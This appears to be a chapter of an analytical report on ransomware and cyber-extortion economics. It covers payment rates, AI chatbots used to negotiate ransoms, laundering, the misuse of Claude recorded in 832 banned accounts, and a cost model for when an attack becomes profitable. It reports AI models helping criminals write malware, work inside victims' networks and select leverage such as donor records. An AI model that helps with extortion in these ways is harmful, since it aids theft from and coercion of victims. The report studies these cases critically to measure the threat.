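A victim who pays for a key to locked files can test it immediately, but nobody can verify that the criminals have deleted stolen files, because they may have other copies. In an earlier review, Coveware by Veeam advises companies to treat stolen data as permanently compromised.

When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers used to consider such a promise fairly safe. They reasoned that LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Their advice had seemed sound because victims who paid seldom saw their data published, but unpublished data had not necessarily been deleted.

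Things went wrong much faster for Klue, a market-intelligence company. In June 2026 thieves stole sales records that Klue was managing for its customers. Klue told the customers that a group called Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete the data, reportedly after a ransom payment. A second group then posted what appeared to be some of the same data and demanded its own ransom, apparently after Icarus had also been broken into.

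Coveware accepts that paying may reduce the risk of publication for a while. To judge how likely that is, its staff look at a group's past behavior, including its prices, its leaks and whether its keys worked. They have much less of this history for one-person and very small operations, which made up 17 percent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13 percent in the first. AI may help lone criminals break into more networks, but they would still lack a record of keeping promises. JADEPUFFER's operator would probably have failed even a test decryption after the first attack, because nobody seems to have kept the key.

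### How many victims pay

In the second quarter of 2026, 19 percent of the victims Coveware dealt with paid, the lowest share it has recorded. When the criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything, 15 percent paid.

Chainalysis traces payments on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transfers. It also found a record low for 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the figure as 28 percent, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives it as 28.8 percent. The security firm Sophos (2026), which surveys organisations hit by ransomware, found a much higher figure.

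| Source | Victims covered | Latest share that paid | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware by Veeam | Cases the firm handled | 19% in the second quarter of 2026 | 36% in the second quarter of 2024 |
| Chainalysis, as reported by Computing | Traced payments, set against a count of claimed attacks | 28.8% in 2025 | 63.8% in 2024 |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted | 48% in the 2026 survey | About 50% on average over four years |

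These figures measure different things. Coveware says its cases are not a representative sample, and it generally advises clients not to pay. The Sophos figure leaves out victims of pure data theft, who pay least often in Coveware's cases.

The Chainalysis payment rate depends heavily on how many attacks criminals claim, and that number rose 50 percent in 2025. If criminals had claimed 100 attacks in 2024 and 150 in 2025, the number of paying victims would have fallen by a third, from about 64 to 43, while the rate fell by more than half. The 2025 rate may also rise later, because Chainalysis keeps finding payments it missed. It had traced about $820 million for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million, much as its 2024 figure grew from $813 million to $892 million.

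Criminals collected about as much as the year before, from fewer victims. The median payment in the Chainalysis data rose 368 percent, to nearly $60,000. In Coveware's cases, the average payment rose 176 percent in a single quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Income per case, which is the average payment multiplied by the share of victims who paid, rose from roughly $157,000 to $357,000 even though more victims refused. Most of this increase came from a few very large payments, many of them from law firms whose client records the Silent Ransom group had threatened to publish.

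### Why criminals might want a negotiating bot

Silent Ransom relies on people at nearly every stage. Its members call employees while posing as IT support, and some have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. A group that expects a seven-figure payment has little reason to save money on a negotiator.

Other groups attack more companies and ask each for less. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the ransomware group Akira this way and says the approach leads to a higher payment rate than average. It also requires more negotiations for each dollar earned. Anthropic expects AI to push criminals further in this direction, because cheaper break-ins make more victims worth attacking. That would leave more negotiations for people or AI to handle.

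The falling payment rate may be another reason gangs try new ways of negotiating. *Beyond the Hype*, a RUSI commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, argues that cybercriminals usually innovate because they have lost a source of income, and less often because a new technology has appeared. If so, gangs would be changing how they negotiate more because victims refuse to pay than because chatbots are available. Lyne and MacColl also think that AI has not yet fundamentally changed cybercrime.

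### GLOBAL GROUP's chat panel

In June 2025, someone using the name "$$$" announced a ransomware service called GLOBAL GROUP on a cybercrime forum. The security firm Picus examined its malware and servers and concluded that it was mostly a rebranding of two older operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports one new feature, an AI chatbot that opened negotiations with victims.

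Victims who followed the instructions reached a private chat page with a countdown timer, where they could upload a locked file for a free test decryption. The affiliate behind the attack could follow the conversation from a phone, set the deadline and take over. Picus thought this would reduce affiliates' work and let talks continue when no criminal was available. Another security firm, EclecticIQ, thought it could help affiliates who don't speak English, according to CyberInsider.

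These are mostly descriptions of what the panel could do. The evidence of actual use is a set of chat transcripts that Picus reviewed, with demands of up to 9.5 bitcoin, then worth about $1 million. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025) attributes the demands to the chatbots, whereas Infosecurity Magazine says only that they appeared in the transcripts. Affiliates could write in the same chat, so a person may have set the amounts. Neither account mentions a victim who paid after talking to the bot.

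The chatbot also helped GLOBAL GROUP advertise to criminals. ISACA, an association for IT professionals, cites the chatbot and the Qilin group's in-house legal service as examples of how ransomware services compete for affiliates. ISACA describes the GLOBAL operation as defunct by 2026. A chatbot can attract affiliates even if it is bad at persuading victims, and the group's disappearance doesn't show how well this one worked.

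Gangs also used automated messages in ransom chats before GLOBAL GROUP. SC Media describes negotiation pages run by Black Basta, Hive and other gangs that gave automated replies and scripted warnings beside a countdown timer. A recipient may not be able to tell whether a language model wrote a message or a program sent a stock reply, so some reports of "AI" negotiators may be about scripts.

### What negotiators have seen

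Some evidence suggests that groups other than GLOBAL GROUP also use chatbots to negotiate. A negotiator named Caiazzo told Insurance Business, in *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments*, that in the past year his side had often dealt with an AI chatbot at first. The bots pose as people and collect information from the victim. A live criminal takes over once the talks pass a threshold, such as a certain ransom amount or length of time.

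Caiazzo's account comes from negotiations, which makes it better evidence than a forum advertisement. But he doesn't say how many cases there were, and he saw only the messages that reached his side. A sudden change in style might mean that a person had replaced a bot, or that one criminal had replaced another.

Josh Taylor, an analyst at the security firm Fortra, likewise writes that attackers use AI to handle more victims while people concentrate on complex or valuable ones, in an article excerpted in Fortra's *Hackers are using AI bots to scale ransomware negotiations* (2026). SANS (2026), which trains security staff, adds that AI lets criminals keep pressuring victims in English at any hour. Neither excerpt describes a particular negotiation.

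AI can also help a human negotiator without talking to the victim. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that FulcrumSec, a data-extortion group active since about September 2025, uses AI to find leverage to get more money from victims. Claude did similar work for GTG-2002 when it picked out a church's donor records.

Criminals probably stay in these talks because they want control. A model can write any message the negotiation requires, and the handover Caiazzo describes comes when a mistake would cost more. In scam compounds, senior staff similarly take over from low-level workers to extract the money. One practical argument for leaving more to software is that it doesn't stop answering. In January 2020 a gang dealing with Coveware disappeared for several weeks, then explained that a virus had sickened its whole team. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse until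 the COVID-19 pandemic reached the rest of the world.

### Receiving the ransom

Bitcoin accounted for 97 percent of the ransom payments reported to FinCEN. Criminals collected the vast majority of payments in wallets they held themselves, not in accounts at a company. Anyone can create such a wallet in moments without showing identification, and it can receive money with nobody present.

This leaves very little for AI to do. An ordinary program can check whether a payment has arrived, and GTG-5004's ransomware kit was advertised with one. A person may still want sole control of the wallet's private key, since whoever has it can take the ransom. But investigators who trace a payment to a blockchain address can't tell from the address whether a person or an agent controls it. In the cases involving AI agents, nobody has reported who held the keys.

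Payments reported to FinCEN included $2 billion in bitcoin and about $26 million in Monero, a currency designed to resist tracing. Only one payment was in Tether, a stablecoin. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar. That stability might appeal to criminals, but Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) points out that the companies issuing stablecoins often freeze funds when they learn of criminal use.

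Fraudsters can collect wages from a fraudulent job through payroll and payments for dating-app coins through an app store. To collect by bank transfer, as they did after the fake video meetings in Hong Kong and Singapore, they need an account in somebody's name. Money mules provide these accounts, and police can trace a payment to a mule much more easily than to the person who planned the fraud.

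### Who launders it, and for how much

Bitcoin in a private wallet is hard for the authorities to freeze. It is also hard to spend, because anyone can follow the coins on the blockchain and the exchanges that convert them into ordinary money usually require an identity check. FinCEN found that ransomware gangs still used exchanges for laundering.

Extortionists can also hire specialists to launder the money. Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). These networks had grown from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800. The ransoms Chainalysis traced that year came to about 1 percent of the $82 billion. Launderers therefore have plenty of other business, and a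 new extortionist does not have to build a laundering system.

Much of the money comes from theft. North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or 59 percent of everything stolen, according to Chainalysis figures in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). Chainalysis also remarked on how skilled the country had become at laundering it. Such totals are probably too low because, as *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) explains, tracing firms report only what they can establish with more than 99 percent accuracy and so miss a good deal.

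The totals are for the money moved, not the launderers' commission. For a related service, hosting laptops and passing on wages, court records show that Christina Chapman's fees came to about 1 percent of what the North Korean workers earned. A professional who understood the risk would presumably charge more, and so might anyone handling a ransom that police were already tracing.

Mixing services such as Cryptomixer can automate some of the laundering without a language model. AI agents could in principle also move coins between wallets, but neither Anthropic nor the other investigators of the AI cases describe a model laundering the proceeds. They may have been unable to see it, because the blockchain records transfers but not whether a person or a model directed them.

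### GTG-50020's verified accounts

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking data thief, provides the clearest example of automation near the end of the process. Anthropic found that this actor had built what it calls a "fraud account factory". Bots opened accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, passed the identity checks and saved the verified accounts for later.

Anthropic does not report that GTG-50020 used these accounts to launder money, though a launderer with a supply of them could spread funds among several and replace any that an exchange closed. It doesn't say how many accounts there were or describe a ransom passing through any of them, and marketplace accounts can also be used to defraud buyers. It also doesn't say how much of the work a language model did. "Bots" can be ordinary scripts, in which case Claude may have helped build the system without running it.

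The same actor also intercepted identity checks. Victims arrived at an imitation verification site and completed a check with the genuine service, while the actor captured their documents and the verified session. The actor could then access the service as the victim.

In this method, a real person took the identity check without knowing who would benefit, so the group did not need AI to invent a convincing one. North Korean teams get similar help from Americans who lend their identities for money. Unlike them, GTG-50020 did not have to recruit or pay anyone, but it had to deceive a new victim for each identity.

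There is less evidence that criminals get past banks or exchanges with identity documents made by AI. Scammers made fake bar association cards with ChatGPT to convince fraud victims, who could not easily inspect them. Anthropic's account of the synthetic-identity service has too little detail to show whether such documents get past banks or exchanges. Forged papers do help some criminals open accounts, but the North Korean cases in which they appear do not establish that AI made them.

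People are still involved in this last step partly because AI has no legal identity. An account must be in someone's name, whether a paid mule's, an impersonated victim's or an invented person's. Software can submit the application, as GTG-50020's bots did, but when suspicious money arrives, the exchange can still freeze the account and ask the holder to explain where it came from.

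## How common AI use is, and what it earns

The cases described so far can't show how common AI use is, because investigators choose which ones to publish. To measure it, someone would have to take a large sample of crimes, selected without regard to AI use, and establish how the criminals carried out each one. Nobody appears to have done this. Three other sources of data can answer narrower questions than the headlines suggest. Anthropic has published figures on a large group of banned accounts, security firms have surveyed victims, and Chainalysis has compared scammers' earnings.

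### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from the larger number banned that year because they had enough detail about each one to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

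| Activity | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Developing attack tools | 69% | Accounts |
| Hiding files or code | 64.7% | Accounts |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% | Accounts |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% | Accounts |
| Exfiltration (copying data out of a network) | 2.8% | Observations |
| Impact (damage such as encrypting files) | 2.8% | Observations |

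Most of these users had Claude help them prepare attacks. Of the 574 accounts that developed tools, 560 were working on malware. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. GTG-2002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used Claude extensively inside networks, were therefore unusual even among the hackers Anthropic caught.

The two figures of 2.8 percent are shares of observations, not of people. An average account produced about 17 observations, and 2.8 percent of the 13,873 observations is about 390. If each of those 390 came from a different account, nearly half of the accounts would have used Claude for exfiltration. The real share is probably lower, but the figure doesn't mean that fewer than 3 percent of hackers had Claude help them copy stolen data.

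The way Anthropic selected the accounts also limits the study. Someone who asked one or two questions may not have left enough detail to be included, so the sample probably leans towards heavy users. Of the 832 accounts, 80 percent had misused Claude Code. The sample includes spies as well as criminals. Anthropic had banned all the accounts under its rules on hacking, so the study is little help in understanding romance scams or fraudulent jobs. ATT&CK also has no category for negotiating a ransom or laundering it.

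Most importantly, the study has no total to compare its cases against. Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, and nobody knows how many hackers used another company's model or none. The 69 percent describes what a selected group of AI users did with AI, not the share of hackers who use AI to write malware.

### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm requested, and how much harm followed or could have followed.

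The researchers added these parts together. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who wrote working malware can get a substantial score even if there is no known victim. This makes sense for a company deciding which accounts need attention, but a high score is not evidence that an attack succeeded, and the researchers say it does not predict success either.

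The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The timing makes better detection a plausible explanation. By August 2025, shortly before the second half began, Anthropic was building new ways to detect the kind of extortion GTG-2002 had carried out. If it became better at noticing people working inside victims' networks, more of them would appear among the later bans even if criminals hadn't changed their behaviour.

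The researchers also point to changes in what users asked for. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 percent, while tool development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. These changes could reflect a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but better detection of activity inside networks would produce the same pattern.

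Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. They give percentages for the two halves but not the number of accounts in each, and a count of bans would also depend on detection.

The researchers removed technical skill from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By Anthropic's own assessment, more skilled users were only slightly more likely to be dangerous. This gives some support to the idea that AI lets less capable people do harmful things, although the researchers did not observe what anyone could do without Claude.

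### What Verizon's breach report adds

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* looks like a good check on Anthropic's figures. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors.

Anthropic supplied the analysis of attackers' AI use in Verizon's report. It gave Verizon 11 months of data on people misusing Claude, then added a twelfth month for its own study. Verizon reports that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and Anthropic reports a median of 16. The two figures are similar because they come from largely the same accounts. Neither is an estimate of how many of the 22,000 breaches involved AI.

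Verizon also compared the AI-assisted development with existing malware. Most of it used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 known malware examples doing the same thing. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. These users were mostly using AI to produce kinds of software that criminals already had. Such software can still matter to someone who could not have written it without AI, as it did to the ransomware seller GTG-5004.

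At least one news site attributed a much larger role to AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* says that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31 percent of recent breaches. In Verizon's summary, 31 percent is the share of breaches that began with hackers exploiting a vulnerability, with or without AI. The summary doesn't say how many of those hackers used AI.

### "AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks"

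In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported on a survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems. Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

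According to Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 84 percent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". CBS News describes the figure as the share of surveyed victims who experienced such attacks. These measures differ because 69 percent of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the past year. If an organisation suffered three attacks and one involved AI, it would count as a victim of an AI attack, but AI would have been used in only a third of its attacks.

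Semperis also reports that 40 percent of respondents said they were victims of an AI-based attack, and 44 percent said attackers had exploited their AI agents or systems. It does not explain how it arrived at the headline figure of 84 percent, but it may have added these two groups together.

If so, "linked" covers two different situations, and the larger group consists of companies whose own AI the attackers exploited. An intruder who takes over a company's AI assistant and uses it to search the files is using AI, but did not need a model to plan the attack, write the malware or break in. Companies that install more AI systems also give intruders more to exploit, so this part of the figure could rise even if criminals did not use AI more themselves.

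It is also unclear how the respondents knew. A victim's IT staff usually see an email, malware and a ransom note, which don't reliably show who or what wrote them. Even Bitdefender could only infer from the timing of commands that a model had probably helped attack the UK schools. In November 2026, Baciu called that attack the first of its kind the company had investigated. Some of Semperis's respondents may have had good evidence, such as records from their own AI systems, but others may have guessed from a well-written email.

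The respondents may also differ from ransomware victims in general. Semperis found that 59 percent of their organisations had paid a ransom, compared with 31 percent of victims in Verizon's data.

A Proofpoint survey has similar problems. CISO Community's *AI-Powered Ransomware Makes Attackers More Successful, Survey* (2026) reports that 65 percent of the organisations hit by ransomware said criminals' use of AI had made the attack more effective. To judge that, a victim would have to know that the criminals used AI and how the attack would have gone without it, so the answers are better evidence of what security staff believe than of AI's effect.

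Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, gave a more cautious assessment than the survey's headline. In an article by Greenberg for the technology site Digit, he said AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it, such as phishing and credential theft. This is reasonably consistent with the banned accounts, whose users mostly wanted help with preparation.

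### The withdrawn 80 percent claim

A year earlier, researchers at MIT and the company Safe Security had reported a similar number. Dataconomy stated without qualification in the headline of *MIT Sloan* (2025) that 80 percent of ransomware attacks used AI. Particle.news' *AI Now Powers 80% of Ransomware, MIT Sloan–Safe Security Study Finds* reports that the researchers examined about 2,800 incidents.

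MIT withdrew the paper after security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised it. Beaumont, who later complained that Anthropic's reports lacked technical evidence, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The paper even included Emotet, a malware operation that began in 2014.

Even a sample as large as 2,800 incidents can't correct a mistake in deciding which ones involved AI. If researchers label a whole group as an AI user, every attack by that group counts towards the total, whether or not the attack used AI. Semperis's 84 percent doesn't confirm the 80 percent figure, because the 84 percent comes from victims' answers to a survey and the 80 percent from a withdrawn classification of incidents.

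### PromptLock, the ransomware that was a research project

In August 2025 the security firm ESET said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a language model to write its attack scripts while it ran. ESET had discovered it on VirusTotal and had not seen it used against a victim.

PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University, the same group that built the automated ransomware system mentioned earlier. They had uploaded PromptLock to VirusTotal during testing. ESET correctly reported that the program existed and used a language model, and warned that it might be only a proof of concept. But many people who read the first headlines probably assumed that criminals had made it.

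The mistake matters for other cases because investigators often treat an upload to VirusTotal as a sign that malware is circulating. Anthropic did so with the Russian-speaking developer's programs, but it also knew where the malware came from because it had the developer's conversations with Claude, while ESET had only the file.

Claims to be first are also hard to compare. Sysdig made one for JADEPUFFER nearly a year after PromptLock, and Bitdefender made one for a mix of human and AI work. Each company can be right about the cases it has seen without knowing about crimes that went undetected.

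### Victim counts and criminal forums

Security Magazine's *New Research* (2026) attributes a 389 percent increase in ransomware victims to AI-driven cybercrime. Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats* reports that the security firm KELA counted 7,549 victims in 2025, up 45 percent.

KELA's figures imply about 5,200 victims in 2024, while a 389 percent rise to the same final total would have started from only about 1,540. The two reports may count different victims or cover different periods, but the gap between these starting figures is much larger than the increase KELA measured. Even an accurate count would not show why the number rose. More groups could be competing for affiliates, or groups could be publishing more victims' names because fewer victims pay.

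Criminal forums give more direct evidence, because people there discuss the tools they want. Sophos examined four of them in 2023 and found about 100 posts on AI across two of the forums, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many users were sceptical. That was before coding agents, and Halcyon's count from early 2026 suggests that interest has grown a great deal since.

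Forum posts can overstate or understate how much criminals use AI. A seller may advertise an AI tool that nobody buys, while someone who translates messages with ChatGPT has no reason to mention it on a forum. Scam-compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues about daily ChatGPT use that forum posts would probably not reveal. The interviews and Anthropic's study suggest that criminals use AI widely for writing and preparation, and much less often to carry out an intrusion. Neither source can give a percentage for crime as a whole.

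### Do scams linked to AI earn more?

In 2026 Chainalysis compared cryptocurrency scams linked by payments to sellers of AI tools with scams that had no such link. The linked scams took in $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 the others took in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

| Measure | Linked to AI sellers | No link found | Ratio |
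|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The daily revenue comes from Tom's Hardware, and the number of transfers comes from The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the linked scams and $133 for the rest. On these figures, the linked scams received roughly the same amount per transfer as the rest, but about nine times as many transfers.

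This division is only rough. Investment Executive puts the average scam loss in 2025 at $2,764, far more than either result, so the daily figures may be medians or measure something else. They still suggest that the groups differ mainly in volume.

Chainalysis compared different gangs, not the same gang before and after it bought AI tools, so that difference may not be due to AI. AI could produce it by letting each worker talk to more people, and The Next Web interprets it as the same operation reaching more people and persuading more of them to pay. A gang with nine times as many workers would also receive more transfers.

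Larger gangs are more likely to buy AI tools because they have the money, the staff to use them, and enough conversations to make automation worthwhile. They can also afford more phone numbers, advertisements and money mules, all of which would raise their income without AI. Higher earnings may therefore have led to the AI purchases rather than resulted from them. An operation that has run for longer has also had more time to collect money and to make a purchase that Chainalysis can trace. This would inflate the gap in earnings per operation, but not in the daily figures.

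The comparison is between scams that visibly bought AI with cryptocurrency and all other scams, some of which probably used AI just as much. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis used data on known scammers who had bought AI tools through payments on the blockchain. A scammer who used ChatGPT for free, paid for it by card or used a stolen API key could easily end up in the group without a link. Some of the Cambodian networks that OpenAI banned might be in that group too.

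Chainalysis wrote somewhat cautiously that its measurements "suggest both higher operational efficiency and potentially broader victim reach". Tom's Hardware went further, describing AI-powered scams as significantly more effective. To support that claim, Chainalysis would need to track gangs from before they bought AI tools and compare them with gangs of similar size and age that bought none. If the buyers' income then grew faster, AI would be a much better explanation.

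Burns Koven (2026) argued in testimony to a US Senate committee that blockchain data can reveal the main parts of the supply chain behind scams. The data suits this purpose because it records who paid whom, but it does not show how buyers used the tools they bought.

Victims who complain to the FBI can report how much they lost and what the scammer told them, but they seldom know whether a model wrote the messages. A victim may notice a clumsy deepfake but not realize that months of fluent conversation came from a chatbot. Complaints are therefore better for tracking losses from a type of fraud than for estimating how much AI added to those losses.

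### When an attack is worth its cost

AI could change who gets attacked even if it never made a victim more likely to pay. An attack makes money on average when

*p* × *S* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the victim pays, *S* is the sum paid and *C* is what the attack costs the criminals. The smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile is therefore *C* divided by *p*.

Suppose, using invented costs, that a ransomware attack takes 160 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, plus $1,000 for a stolen login and rented servers, for a total of $9,000. With an AI agent, the same attack takes eight hours of human work and $100 of model use, and the other expenses stay the same, for a total of $1,500. In both cases, 30 percent of victims pay, which is close to the share in Verizon's data.

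| What the victim would pay | Average income at 30% | Profit at a cost of $9,000 | Profit at a cost of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140,000 | $42,000 | $33,000 | $40,500 |
| $30,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | −$6,000 | $1,500 |
| $5,000 | $1,500 | −$7,500 | $0 |
| $3,000 | $900 | −$8,100 | −$600 |

The ransom in the top row is close to the median in Verizon's report, $139,875. Attacking a victim of that size was already very profitable, and AI raises the profit by less than a quarter. The change is greater for smaller ransoms. AI lowers the break-even payment from $30,000 to $5,000, so it is now profitable to attack a business that could pay only $10,000.

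Criminals may not turn to small businesses straight away, because attacking large companies would still earn them more. In the 160 hours that one attack used to take, they could now carry out 20. Those 20 attacks would earn $30,000 on average against victims who would pay $10,000, and $810,000 against victims who would pay $140,000. Small businesses are most at risk from criminals who can't find and break into enough large companies.

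The price of the model has little effect on whether an attack is profitable. The headline of Sandle's *AI-powered ransomware has arrived* (2026) puts the cost of launching an attack at less than a coffee, and the New York University researchers estimated that a full run of their prototype would use about 70 cents' worth of a commercial model. In the illustration, making the model free would only lower the break-even payment from $5,000 to about $4,670. Nearly all the savings come from the 152 hours of work that people no longer do.

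Those savings disappear if too few victims of the cheaper attack pay. At a cost of $1,500 per attack, a 5 percent payment rate would put the break-even payment back at $30,000. In JADEPUFFER's first attack, for example, nobody kept the key, so a victim who learned this would have had no reason to pay for it.

Negotiation also takes time, even when the ransom is small. If each victim required another 20 hours of human work, the cost would rise by $1,000 and the break-even payment to about $8,300. Some criminals may already lack the time to negotiate. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that hackers are launching so many AI-based attacks that they are too busy to collect the ransoms.

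There is weak evidence that ransom payments are getting smaller. In Verizon's data, ransomware rose from 44 to 48 percent of breaches while the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Cheaper attacks on smaller companies could have caused both changes, but the median would also fall if companies of the same size had become better at bargaining. Verizon does not report how many of these attacks used AI.
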